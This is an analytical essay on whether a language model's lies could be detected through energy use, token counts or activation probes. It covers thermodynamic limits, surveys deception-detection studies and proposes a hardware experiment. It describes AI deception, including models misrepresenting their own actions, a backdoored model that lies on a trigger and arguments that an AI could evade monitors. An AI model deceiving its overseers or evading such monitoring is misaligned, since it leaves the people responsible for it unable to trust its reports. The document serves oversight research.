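Here k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 K, slightly above room temperature, the bound is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

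The same reasoning applies to larger operations that lose information. Suppose a circuit adds two random 8-bit numbers, keeps an 8-bit sum that wraps around at 256, and discards the original numbers. It started with 16 random bits and has 8 left, so it must release at least 8 × 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules of heat. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* uses a similar example and contrasts it with moving a bit, which has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

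Experiments support the bound. Bérut and colleagues tested it with a microscopic bead that could sit in either of two wells (*Nature*, 2012). The average heat released approached the bound when they erased the bit slowly. *Information Thermodynamics of Agents* (2025) cites a 2016 test on nanomagnetic memory bits, and *Information Is Not Physical* (2026) also cites work with optically trapped particles. These experiments used single bits under careful control, so they show how little heat an erasure can release, not how much a GPU releases.

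### Storage and reversible computation

The first step of the deception argument is about keeping two things in memory, but Landauer's bound doesn't apply to storage. *Information Is Not Physical* emphasises that erasing a bit requires energy, while keeping one in an ideal memory does not. Copying also requires no energy in principle. Wolpert (2018), in *Extending Landauer's Bound from Bit Erasure to Arbitrary Computation*, describes an ideal process that copies a state into a blank memory without error or work.

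*Information Physics of Intelligence* points out that bits stored in real memory need refreshing and calculates that each refresh takes at least kT ln 2 of energy per bit. But a GPU's main memory refreshes its contents at regular intervals regardless of what they are, so a bit that helps to represent a lie needs no more refreshing than any other bit. The bound also does not depend on whether a statement is true. Erasing "Sydney" takes the same minimum energy as erasing any equally random string of the same length.

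The second step is about processing, and here the objection comes from Charles Bennett, a physicist who worked on the energy requirements of computers. Ordinary computation loses information at almost every step. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1:

| Inputs | Output of an ordinary AND gate | Output of a gate that also keeps its inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
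| 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

If the ordinary gate outputs 0, there is no way to tell which of three inputs it received. The second gate is logically reversible, because every output corresponds to exactly one input. A computer built from such gates would gradually fill its memory with leftovers, and erasing them would cost energy. Bennett found a way around this:

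1. The computer runs the whole computation with reversible gates and keeps every intermediate result.
2. It copies the answer into a blank part of its memory.
3. It runs the computation backwards, which turns the intermediate results back into blanks without erasing them.

A deceptive system could, in principle, work out the truth, invent a lie, plan how to defend it, copy out the lie and then undo the rest of the computation, leaving only the input and the answer. Its thermodynamic minimum energy use would be no higher than that of an honest system with the same input and an answer of the same length.

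The computer still has to clear its memory before the next question, whether its last answer was honest or deceptive. Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues (2024), in *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?*, stress that a full cycle, in which a new input overwrites the old one, unavoidably dissipates energy.

No commercial chip runs a language model reversibly. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) notes that, because of practical limits, even reversible computers always use some energy. A deceptive model on an ordinary GPU might therefore use more energy if it performed more operations. Landauer's principle doesn't require this, though, because extra processing doesn't necessarily erase more information.

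### The bound compared with a GPU

Suppose that a lie did cause a billion extra erasures for one token. At the bound, they would release 2.9 × 10⁻¹² joules. For comparison:

| Event | Energy in joules |
|---|---|
| Erasing one random bit, at the bound | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Erasing a billion random bits, at the bound | 2.9 × 10⁻¹² |
| One 16-bit operation on an A100, as measured by Kimpson and colleagues | 1.1 to 2.2 × 10⁻¹² |
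| A GPU drawing 700 W for a 20-millisecond decode step | 14 |

The billion erasures use about as much energy as one to three arithmetic operations. To detect them, an observer would have to measure a change of about one part in 5 trillion in the step's energy, which is far below the noise of any power sensor.

If a meter showed an extra watt throughout the 20-millisecond step, the excess energy would be 0.02 joules. Erasures at the Landauer bound would have to number about 7 × 10¹⁸ to account for it. A GPU of this class performs at most about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, or 2 × 10¹³ during the step, so each operation would have to erase about 350,000 additional bits.

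An extra watt is still possible, but it would come from the chip's ordinary inefficiency. At the A100's energy per operation, 0.02 joules is enough for 9 to 18 billion operations. That is about one additional forward pass through a model with 5 to 9 billion weights, counting one multiplication and one addition per weight. Anyone predicting an extra watt needs evidence that deception causes billions of extra operations, or a similarly large change in how the chip performs them.

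GPUs use far more energy than the Landauer bound, which is a minimum. Wolpert and colleagues call the bound "almost useless for analyzing real-world computers". *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts the minimum energy per token at 3.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, assuming each token carries 12 bits of information, and estimates that actual systems use about 10¹⁹ times as much.

Part of the gap comes from speed. A process that has to finish in a limited time generates extra entropy, σ, beyond the minimum. One of the results that Wolpert and colleagues describe is

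σ ≥ (Σ|p₀(x) − p₁(x)|)² / 2A

where p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of each state before and after, and A is the average number of times the physical system jumps between states. For the erasure of a random bit, the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If the bit jumps five times on average, σ is at least 0.1, which adds 0.1 kT to the minimum heat. A faster process with less time for jumps has a higher minimum.

*Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks* (2025) describes a small network that reads handwritten digits, using the physics of the device to compute. When the inputs changed slowly, the work needed to present them was inversely proportional to the time taken. When they changed too fast, the network couldn't keep up and its accuracy fell to chance. The energy used to process an image therefore depends partly on the operating speed, whatever the image contains.

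### True and false answers of equal length

A dense language model asked for the capital of Australia performs the same number of operations whether it answers "Canberra" or "Sydney", assuming that each is one token and that the context length and runtime are the same. For either answer, the model uses the same layers and weights and attends to the same number of earlier tokens. It also scores its whole vocabulary before it writes a token, so it calculates a score for both cities either way.

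A model also needs no extra memory to represent the truth alongside the lie. The hidden state is the same size whether it represents one city or two, and the size of the key-value cache doesn't depend on what the tokens mean.

For his estimate, Carlsmith assumes that a network with 1,000 layers takes fewer than 10,000 consecutive steps per input, and that the decision to pretend takes at least ten of them. Deception then uses about 0.1% of the computation that could otherwise go into doing the task well. Because the network is a fixed size, the deceptive reasoning displaces other work. The model might perform slightly worse, but it would carry out just as many operations.

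Power can still differ between an honest answer and a lie, because bit flips, skipped zeros and the choice of experts all depend on the values in the computation. But there is no general reason for a lie to use more power.

A lie may use less energy than the truth if it is shorter. A model that has deleted a file could deny it in five tokens or explain what happened in 60. At 14 joules per token, the denial takes 70 joules and the explanation 840. A lie can also require less thought. Working out that 37 times 43 is 1,591 takes some arithmetic, but someone who wants to give a wrong answer can name almost any number. Carlsmith's murderer has to work harder than the innocent person because someone is asking detailed questions, but a liar whom nobody questions can stop after one sentence.

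### No honest run to subtract

The fourth step of the argument refers to an excess, which is a difference between two runs:

excess = E(deceptive run) − E(honest run)

In a laboratory, a researcher can tell a model to lie in one run and be honest in another, but someone monitoring a model in use has only one run. If a 100-token answer took 1,414 joules, they can't tell from that reading alone whether an honest answer would have taken 1,400, 1,414 or 2,000.

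The monitor could try to produce the missing run by asking the same question again with an instruction to be honest. But that instruction lengthens the prompt, and the new answer will probably have a different length. A deceptive model might also ignore the instruction and lie again, so the monitor would need another way to tell whether the second run was honest, and it could apply that method directly to the first run.

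The monitor could also compare the run's energy use with the average of many runs it believes to be honest. This can work only if the excess energy is large compared with the normal variation between honest runs. Those runs vary in length and difficulty and, on a shared server, in which other users' requests are in the same batch.

Even a clear excess in energy use would not identify its cause. A model may use more energy because a calculation is difficult or because it is checking an honest answer twice. It may also need to keep a false story consistent to write a convincing villain for a novel or to play a bluffing game at the user's request. Any of these tasks could use more energy than a simple lie.

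### Mismatch cost

A better version of the argument would start from stochastic thermodynamics, the study of heat and entropy in small systems that may be changing quickly. Unlike Landauer's bound, it can account for all the heat of a computation. Wolpert divides the total into three parts:

Q / kT = [S(p₀) − S(p₁)] + [D(p₀‖q₀) − D(p₁‖q₁)] + R

- The first bracket is the Landauer cost, the fall in entropy between the initial distribution p₀ and the final distribution p₁.
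- The second bracket is the mismatch cost. Any physical process wastes least when its inputs follow a particular distribution, q₀. If the actual inputs follow a different one, it wastes more. The same process turns q₀ into q₁.
- R is the residual, the waste that would remain even if the inputs followed q₀.

D measures how far one distribution is from another:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x) / q(x))

Take a device that erases one bit and has no residual. After the erasure, the bit is always 0, so the final entropy and the final D are both zero. Suppose the device suits random bits, which are 0 half the time, but the actual bits are 0 in 90% of cases. The Landauer cost is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.33. The mismatch cost is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. The table also shows the other combinations:

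| Share of 0s that suits the device | Actual share of 0s | Landauer cost | Mismatch cost | Total heat, in units of kT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.51 | 1.20 |

In the last two rows, the same device does the same job, but it releases almost four times as much heat when given inputs it is not suited to. Dissipation therefore depends on the distribution of the data as well as on the number of operations.

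This could repair the argument about deception. If a model has unusual activations when it lies, its circuits receive an unusual distribution of inputs, so their mismatch cost might be higher. An honest run and a deceptive run could then perform the same operations but release different amounts of heat.

The repaired argument still doesn't single out deception. Wolpert explains mismatch cost with the example of a computer designed for one user and then used by another whose inputs differ. An honest question in a rare language might be just as unusual as a lie. q₀ also depends on the physical details of the circuits, which chip designers don't tailor to honest conversations. The bits in a lie could happen to be closer to q₀ than the bits in the truth, which would make the mismatch cost lower for the lie.

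Much mismatch cost arises regardless of what the model is doing. In any modern digital computer, the clock makes the circuits repeat the same physical process, so q₀ stays the same between cycles while the distribution of the data usually changes. Wolpert and colleagues report that every repetition generates extra entropy unless the data have settled into a steady pattern.

Wires further limit the theory's usefulness. Wolpert points out that they often produce most of a computer's heat. An ideal wire delivers exactly the bit it receives, so it loses no information, and its Landauer cost and mismatch cost are both zero. All of its heat therefore belongs to R. That heat can depend on whether the wire carries a 0 or a 1, but not on whether the sentence containing the bit is true.

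Researchers have begun to calculate these costs for particular computations. *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression* (2026) does so for fitting a straight line to data, though its Landauer cost leaves out the intermediate steps. *Thermodynamic characterization of message-passing* (2026) points out that one can calculate mismatch cost without a detailed physical model once q₀ and the computation are known. Finding q₀ for a GPU would be a major task. Measuring the power directly would be easier, since the three parts of the formula add up to all the heat. Wattmeter measurements, such as those comparing constant and random matrices on an A100, already include any mismatch cost.

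### Norton's objection to the principle

The philosopher of science John Norton rejects the principle itself as a general law. Norton (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, argues that Landauer and Bennett neglected thermal fluctuations, the constant random motion of molecules. At the scale of single molecules, this motion can undo any step of a computation. Making a step likely to finish requires an increase in entropy:

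ΔS = k ln(W₂ / W₁)

where W₂ is the probability that the step is complete and W₁ the probability that a fluctuation has returned the system to its starting point. For a step to be complete with 99% probability, the ratio is 99 and ΔS is about 4.6k. At 300 K, this wastes 1.9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, more than six times Landauer's bound. By this reasoning every step has such a cost, whether or not it erases anything.

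Norton therefore denies that Bennett's reversible computation could run without dissipation. Bennett's best-known example is an imaginary "Brownian computer". Random thermal motion carries its parts through a logically reversible computation until they fall into an energy trap at the end. Norton compares this drift to a gas expanding freely into a larger space, which releases no heat but is a standard example of an irreversible process because it increases entropy.

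Norton separately objects that Landauer used a formula that is valid only when probabilities describe how often a system visits each state as it moves around, as they do in the physics of heat. A memory has to stay in one state, so a 90% probability of a stored 0 describes only our uncertainty about what it holds. For a memory whose two states have equal entropy, Norton's own analysis gives a minimum entropy increase of k ln 2 per erasure, even if 90% of the stored bits are 0. The general formula gives 0.33k in that case.

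Supporters of the principle have replied. By Norton's account, Bennett accepted in 2003 that the principle depends on the second law and adds no new physics, but defended it as a useful correction to the belief that every elementary act of information processing must dissipate about kT of energy. Norton thinks that belief was roughly right. In 2024 Wayne Myrvold published a proof of the principle that, according to its title, does not neglect fluctuations. Norton counts it among recent works that still neglect them.

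The experiments don't settle the dispute about probability if the bits they erase are equally likely to be 0 or 1, because both sides then expect at least kT ln 2 of heat, or about 0.69 kT. Norton notes that every erasure procedure in the literature releases this much heat whatever the probabilities are. Mismatch cost could also explain this, because a device designed for bits that are equally likely to be 0 or 1 still releases 0.69 kT when 90% of them are 0. Wolpert maintains that a device could be designed for the 90% case instead. In theory, it would first adjust the energies of the two states so that a 90/10 split becomes their equilibrium, and then change them very slowly. An experiment that reliably erased such bits while releasing close to 0.33 kT would support Wolpert, but Norton would expect fluctuations to disrupt the slow steps.

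If Norton is right, part of the deception argument becomes stronger, because every step of a computation must dissipate energy and Bennett's way of avoiding this fails. But on Norton's account, a lie would dissipate more energy than a truthful answer only if it took more steps or needed them to finish more reliably. The amount is also only a few kT per step, billions of times too small for a GPU's power sensor to register.

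### A preprint on "thermodynamic decoupling"

In the preprint *Descriptive versus Regulatory Uncertainty in Bounded Predictive Systems*, Gamal Eldin (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the deception argument. Gamal Eldin argues that language models are "thermodynamically decoupled", meaning that the energy they use doesn't depend on whether their answers are right. According to the preprint, an A100 uses about 400 W during inference whether the model is deriving a correct result or confidently making up an answer.

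The preprint doesn't measure this. Gamal Eldin ran one model on an Apple computer and the others through online services, and recorded no energy use. The experiments measured token entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it strongly favours one. In the larger test, GPT-4o-mini answered 1,000 maths problems at each of three levels:

| Level | Average token entropy | Correct answers |
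|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.172 | 95.0% |
| Medium | 0.167 | 81.9% |
| Hard | 0.186 | 61.8% |

Entropy changed little across levels of difficulty, while accuracy fell by a third. Gamal Eldin concludes that entropy can't help to identify wrong answers, but supporting that conclusion would require comparing right and wrong answers within each level.

The smaller test, on three Llama models, is weaker evidence. Each category had only six tasks, so a significance test could easily have missed a real difference. Gamal Eldin counted entropy as flat if the category averages differed by less than 0.10. The largest model's averages were only 0.09 to 0.10, so its entropy could have nearly doubled from one category to another and still counted as flat.

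The theoretical point still holds despite these problems, since the minimum energy needed to erase a token doesn't depend on whether the token is correct. But the claim that producing right and wrong answers dissipates identical energy is too strong, given how much an A100's power can vary with the values it processes. The tasks also tested for mistakes, and a model that makes a mistake may have no representation of the truth, so the results would be weak evidence about deception even if the preprint had measured power.

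### A claim about extra operations

Carlsmith's original point, that deceiving someone can take extra reasoning, does not depend on the thermodynamics. It is an empirical claim about how many operations a model performs, and it could be true of some models and some lies but not others. Carlsmith is unsure how much extra reasoning deception takes. The amount should be small when the deceiver is much more capable than the people it deceives, and a model with some form of memory might not have to decide anew each time whether to deceive.

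The claim is more relevant to energy use in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. A single forward pass has a fixed length, so extra reasoning within it has to displace other computation, but a reasoning model can write more tokens. If planning a lie took 200 extra tokens at 14 joules each, it would use 2,800 joules, which an ordinary power meter can detect. The 200 extra forward passes would use that energy, and the model's owner could detect them more easily by counting tokens.

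Training might remove such reasoning if it rewarded short answers strongly enough. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* considers a model like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, that starts out with a short piece of scheming in its working. It predicts, with 75% confidence, that a similar amount of further training would not remove the scheming, even with a mild penalty for length. The prediction does not cover whether the model's complete working would be longer than an honest model's. To find out, researchers have to compare the tokens, time or experts used in deceptive and honest runs.

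## Tests of whether misbehaviour or deception leaves a measurable trace

No published study appears to have measured a language model's power draw or energy use while it lied, though researchers have counted the tokens and timed the responses of models told to lie. The closest hardware experiments test for tampering. Experiments on deception mostly measure a model's activations or the length of its reasoning.

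### Tampering and manipulated images

An attacker can change a picture of a cat so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet an image-recognition network labels it a dog. The network's activations may then differ from those for a real picture of a dog. To detect this, a monitor can record traces for many genuine pictures of each kind, then raise an alarm when the network outputs "dog" but the trace is unusual for dogs. EMShepherd does this with electromagnetic traces, and AdvHunter does it with a processor's counts of internal events.

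Other monitors check that a program runs as it should. *ShadowScope* (2025) describes a GPU monitor that detected an attack that made a neural network skip its second layer. This is a large change because it removes a whole block of operations. Building the monitor's counters and checking circuits into the GPU would add only about 0.3% to the power it uses for switching. *ClawGuard* (2026) applies electromagnetic monitoring to AI agents whose workflow an attacker has hijacked. A hijacked agent may use different tools or read different files, which could also change the sequence of operations.

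A manipulated image is easier to detect than a lie, partly because the researchers made the manipulation themselves and know exactly which images to label as manipulated. They can also record thousands of normal traces for each of a few possible answers. There is no comparable set of normal traces for "The file is still there", because a model might write that sentence after many different conversations. A model could also lie in reply to an ordinary question, without any tampered input. And the monitor for images doesn't have to work out what the network represents as true, because a network that calls a cat a dog has simply made a mistake.

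### Would reliable deception take noticeable effort?

If deception took much more computation than honesty, a monitor wouldn't need such subtle signals. People disagree about whether it does. In the comments on Karnofsky's *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023), one reader argued that an AI would have to make a very noticeable effort to be 99.9% sure of not getting caught.

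The argument starts from the price of reliability. If an ordinary randomised algorithm is right two times out of three, running it k times and taking the most common answer makes its error fall exponentially, roughly as e^(−k/10). About 30 runs bring the error down to 5%, and about 69 bring it down to 0.1%. For neural networks, the reader said, using k times as much computation has reduced the error only in proportion to

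k^(−α)

where α is less than 1. Suppose a system gives itself away in 5% of its lies and needs to reduce this to 0.1%, a factor of 50. If α is 0.5, it needs 50² = 2,500 times as much computation. The reader thought that such an effort might be observable, or might leave the system less computation for its actual task.

Karnofsky doubted that avoiding detection would take much computation. People work undercover, or hide their opinion of a colleague for years, mostly by following simple rules such as being pleasant except in the rare case where they could gain a lot by being unpleasant. They also don't have to be perfect, because many situations are ambiguous. If an AI behaved oddly now and then, its developers might put it down to bugs.

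Neither of them had measurements. The scaling argument also relies on error rates in tasks that networks were trained to do, and there is no evidence yet that the rate at which lies fail follows the same curve. Even if it does, the argument is about keeping up a nearly perfect record, and a single lie could still take very little computation.

### Reasoning length when models lie

People tend to take longer to lie than to tell the truth, according to a 2017 meta-analysis of reaction times by Suchotzki and colleagues. Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026) cite this finding in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* and suggest that liars are slower because they have to recall the truth, hold it back, and watch whether the listener believes the lie. For a language model, a comparable delay would have to come mostly from writing more tokens.

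Morales and colleagues therefore counted reasoning tokens, which some models write before they answer. They gave three models 210 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and repeated the set at least 11 times. The model had to play one of three roles: a truth-teller, a liar, or someone who answers without caring what is true. They excluded the few runs in which a truth-teller answered falsely or a liar answered correctly.

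| Model | Reasoning tokens as liar, relative to truth-teller | As indifferent speaker, relative to truth-teller | Correct answers as indifferent speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-e4b | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 11.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.0 times | 2.1 times | 76.1% |
| Qwen-3.5-9b | 3.1 times | 4.0 times | 41.2% |

All three models wrote more when they lied. Gemma also skipped its reasoning entirely in 28.4% of its runs as a truth-teller but only 5.8% of its runs as a liar. (The table includes only the runs in which it did reason.)

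Morales and colleagues included the indifferent role as a control and expected it to take the fewest tokens, because a speaker who doesn't care about the truth doesn't need to keep track of it. Instead it took about as many as lying, and in Qwen's case more. GPT-OSS answered correctly in about three-quarters of its runs in this role and still used twice as many tokens as in the truth-telling role, so the extra tokens can't come only from saying something false.

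Much of the extra reasoning may come from the unusual instructions. Every prompt asked for careful thinking, which conflicts with not caring about the truth, and this conflict came up in some of the reasoning. Qwen sometimes considered whether the role was a test of its safety training. The format also made lying slightly more complicated. Each question had one correct option and three incorrect ones, so after finding the correct option, a liar still had to choose among the other three.

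The difference in length would be visible from outside, because completion time rose with the number of reasoning tokens. The rank correlation between the two was at least 0.97 for the two models that ran locally and 0.78 for GPT-OSS, which ran on an online service. A power meter would probably register the extra tokens too, but the token count is easier to obtain. OpenAI's API reports it to customers even though it hides the raw reasoning.

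These are average differences between groups of runs on the same questions. Morales and colleagues did not test whether the count could identify an individual lie, and a monitor usually has no truthful run of the same question to compare it with.

### Other measurements of length

All the lies in that experiment were instructed, but some evidence suggests that unprompted deception can also involve longer reasoning. According to Morales and colleagues, an after-the-fact analysis of four models in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) found that they wrote more reasoning when they misrepresented their own actions without being told to. That paper counts an output as deceptive if it states the opposite of a truth available to the model and would help with the model's assigned task if someone believed it. This definition doesn't require intent.

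Deceptive answers can be shorter than truthful ones, even if the reasoning before them is longer. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), the deceptive answers in the training data were shorter on average than the truthful ones. A 2024 hackathon project, which Morales and colleagues also cite, found that GPT-3.5-turbo used fewer tokens when deceptive. That model doesn't write separate reasoning, so the count covered only its answers. If a lie adds 200 reasoning tokens and shortens the answer by 50, the total rises by 150, but it would fall by 50 in a model that writes no separate reasoning.

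Difficulty can also cause length and deception to be correlated. *LH-Deception* (2025) gave models a series of 14 tasks under a simulated supervisor, who could send work back until it was satisfactory. Models that needed more rounds deceived the supervisor more often (the correlation across models was 0.72). The paper's explanation is that weaker models struggled to meet the supervisor's requirements and were then more likely to resort to deception. A monitor that flagged long interactions would also flag honest models having trouble with a task.

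### Work inside the forward pass

A lie might require extra computation without adding any tokens. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) looked for this extra computation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They told the model to lie about simple facts, such as the capital of Australia, and converted the hidden state at each layer and token position into the token the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

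Chat software puts a few fixed markers between a question and the model's answer, for example to show where the assistant's turn begins. At these markers, the intermediate layers were already predicting lies such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne". Huan and colleagues then set parts of the network to zero to find out which ones mattered:

- Removing the output of the feed-forward layers at the markers, in about the first 15 layers, often made the model tell the truth.
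- Lying also suffered when the markers could no longer draw on the name of the country, around layer 10, or on the instruction to lie, around layers 11 and 12.
- The position that produces the first word of the lie collected the result from the markers around layer 13.

Silencing 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads reduced lying to about the rate at which the model gives wrong answers when it isn't trying to lie.

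Huan and colleagues did not find the model using the markers in the same way when it told the truth, and they describe the model as stealing computation at these positions to lie. This is the best evidence so far that lying involves distinctive internal computation. But the markers are present in every conversation, so lying changes the numbers that the model processes there without adding any operations, as expected from Carlsmith's argument about networks of fixed size.

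### What the activations reveal

A model's owner can look for this internal work directly. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had models write persuasive arguments for correct and incorrect answers to multiple-choice questions. They trained linear probes to tell the two kinds of argument apart from the activations at each argument's last token.

Probes for deception did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters. Their accuracy was 70 to 80% on models with at least 7 billion, and above 90% on a version trained for reasoning. Accuracy was highest about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Deception may be harder to detect in small models partly because they are worse at producing it. An automatic evaluator judged 66.5% of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses to be deceptive, compared with 79.2% for the largest model. A small model may also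 not represent the right answer internally, in which case a probe could not detect that the model was hiding it.

Boxo and colleagues also removed the direction that a probe had used, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. This took between 20 and nearly 100 rounds in all but the smallest models. The information is therefore spread across many directions, but the probes might also be detecting many incidental differences between good and bad arguments.

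A probe can also pick up the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself. In *Representations in Motion* (2026), a classifier used the path of the hidden state through the layers to sort runs into honest answers, successful lies and failed attempts to lie. It was right 90% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. But along the direction that separated honest runs from lying ones, the failed attempts looked like successful lies. A detector that used only this direction would wrongly flag a model as lying when it was told to lie but didn't.

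Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, tried to distinguish lies from mistakes. One small GPT-2 model learned to answer questions correctly unless the prompt contained a trigger, and then to answer incorrectly. Another, the "naive liar", learned only the incorrect answers. Nyoma compared how varied their hidden states were, using a measure called residual rank:

RR = 1 − (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + …)

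The σ's measure how much of the hidden states across a prompt's tokens lies along each of a series of perpendicular directions, starting with the largest. If the first eight add up to 90 and the rest to 10, the residual rank is 0.1. It averaged 0.165 for the triggered lies, 0.077 for the naive liar and 0.076 for honest answers. Nyoma also told several larger models to lie, and each lie had a higher residual rank than the honest answer to the same question.

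Nyoma acknowledges that the measure can confuse deception with uncertainty. In an unpaired comparison on the smallest of these models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, honest but wrong guesses averaged 0.208 and honest correct answers averaged 0.176. The confusion was smaller on larger models, where lies scored clearly higher than wrong guesses.

Prompt length is a more serious problem. A prompt of eight tokens has at most eight directions, so its residual rank is always zero, and each token added to a short prompt can raise the rank a lot. The instructions to lie made the deceptive prompts longer. In one test, Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length and still identified all 20 lies. But the padding was the word "Note:" repeated, which adds little variety to the hidden states. Different wording could still explain part of the result. In the GPT-2 experiment, too, the deceptive prompts contained a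 trigger that, by Nyoma's description, the naive liar's prompts did not.

One of Nyoma's tests left more of the lie to the model. Two models played a bluffing game in which they had to make the user believe something false, but they weren't told what to say. All 35 lies they invented had a higher residual rank than the truthful answers, and telling the models to hide the deception didn't lower the rank.

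A probe's high score can also collapse when the test conditions change. Nyoma trained a probe on Qwen and tested it on Phi-3, a model from Microsoft. The score was the probability that a random lie ranks above a random honest answer, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe scored 0.96 at first, but close to 0 after Nyoma padded the prompts to equal length, so it now ranked the honest answer above the lie in nearly every pair. The padding affected Phi-3 unusually strongly, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

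*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a similar reversal in a Llama model that came to lie to rivals during training. The score for the last layer's readout fell to 0, as it would if the readout followed what the model was about to say instead of what was true. Readouts from the middle layers still scored between 0.86 and 1. The model's owner can switch to reading a better layer, but a slow power meter measures all the layers together.

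### The shortage of reliable labels

To measure how well a deception detector works, researchers need examples known to be deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks such examples. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something, and give three reasons why apparent examples of it may not qualify.

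The behaviour may be a reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned to react to the name without representing what Alice will believe. The triggered GPT-2 in *Rift* could be a similar case. One way to check is to change what the listener knows and see whether the behaviour changes. A dog that whines to be let out to play, and keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, has probably just learned that whining gets the door opened.

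Another is role-play, in which a model may say something false without trying to deceive anyone. In one widely used test, the model plays a secret agent who must tell the President whether documents are safe after a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false answer, but wrote it like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture and steady voice. When Smith and colleagues asked models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use, the larger and newer ones mostly said no. When asked who had probably written the prompts, Gemini often named an AI safety researcher.

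Third, a prompt can change what the model represents as true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. If the prompt changed how Gemini represents its own identity, "I am Qwen" would be an honest mistake.

A model's written reasoning sometimes states a plan to deceive, which is a good basis for labelling a response deceptive. But if researchers label every other response honest, they will mislabel any deception the model doesn't write about, and a detector could score well just by detecting words about lying. Researchers could look for known falsehoods instead of deception, but they would still have to establish what the model represents as true.

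Some newer experiments partly answer the objection. In Nyoma's bluffing game, the model chooses its own lie, but the user still asks it to bluff. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, 27 to 29% of the deceptive answers came from prompts with no explicit request to deceive. Another language model labelled answers as deceptive by comparing them with facts in the prompt. This comparison can show that an answer is misleading, but not why the model gave it.

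Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones, but they argue that nobody can confirm this without trustworthy examples of strategic lies. The labels are adequate for a study that claims only to detect instructed falsehoods, because the researchers gave the instruction and can check the answer.

### How often an alarm would be right

As with the search for training runs in power telemetry, most alarms can be false if deception is rare, even when the detector has a good test score. The share of alarms that are correct is

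P = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

where s is the share of deceptive answers that the detector catches, f is the share of honest answers that it wrongly flags, and b is the share of all answers that are deceptive. Suppose that b is 1 in 1,000, so that 100,000 answers include 100 deceptive ones:

| Deceptive answers caught | Honest answers wrongly flagged | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
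|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 6% | 94 | 5,994 | about 1 in 65 |
| 97% | 1% | 97 | 999 | about 1 in 11 |
| 94% | 0.1% | 94 | about 100 | about 1 in 2 |

The second row is similar to a published result for linear probes. According to Huan and colleagues, probes by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues detected 95 to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

The detector in the first row could still help reviewers choose which answers to examine. They would have to read about 6,100 answers instead of 100,000, and these would include 94 of the 100 deceptive ones, but they would need another method to tell which ones were deceptive. It would be hard to show that a detector belongs in the third row, because errors in just 1% of the labels would far outnumber the false alarms at a rate of 0.1%.

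### A fair hardware test

An experiment could settle whether a power or electromagnetic trace contains any sign of deception beyond what the answer's length and wording explain. The main difficulty would be ruling out simpler explanations.

One of these is the text itself. Since Alhalawani and colleagues could recognise words in an electromagnetic trace, a classifier might learn that "Sydney" usually means a lie. To prevent this, the experiment could have an agent read a log and then report whether a file still exists, with equal numbers of runs in each of these cases:

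| What the log shows | What the agent reports | Label |
|---|---|---|
| File deleted | "The file was deleted." | Honest |
| File deleted | "The file was retained." | Deceptive |
| File retained | "The file was retained." | Honest |
| File retained | "The file was deleted." | Deceptive |

A classifier that could infer only the log or only the report from the trace would be right half the time. The prompts, any reasoning and the reports should each have the same number of tokens across runs. Honest and deceptive runs should use the same prompt, or the classifier might detect an instruction rather than deception, as the timing attack on an agent's approval rule did. Researchers could run one prompt repeatedly until the model had answered both honestly and deceptively. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* obtained its pairs of truthful and deceptive answers by repeated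 sampling, with up to ten retries.

Matching token counts would remove the one effect researchers have already found, so the experimenters should first measure total energy with answers and reasoning at their natural lengths, then repeat the measurement with the lengths matched.

Tests for deception would also need honest controls that take as much work as lying. For example, a teacher could ask the model for a plausible wrong option for a quiz. The model would have to find the right answer, avoid it and choose something believable, without deceiving anyone. Difficult calculations with honest answers would also show whether the classifier was only detecting effort.

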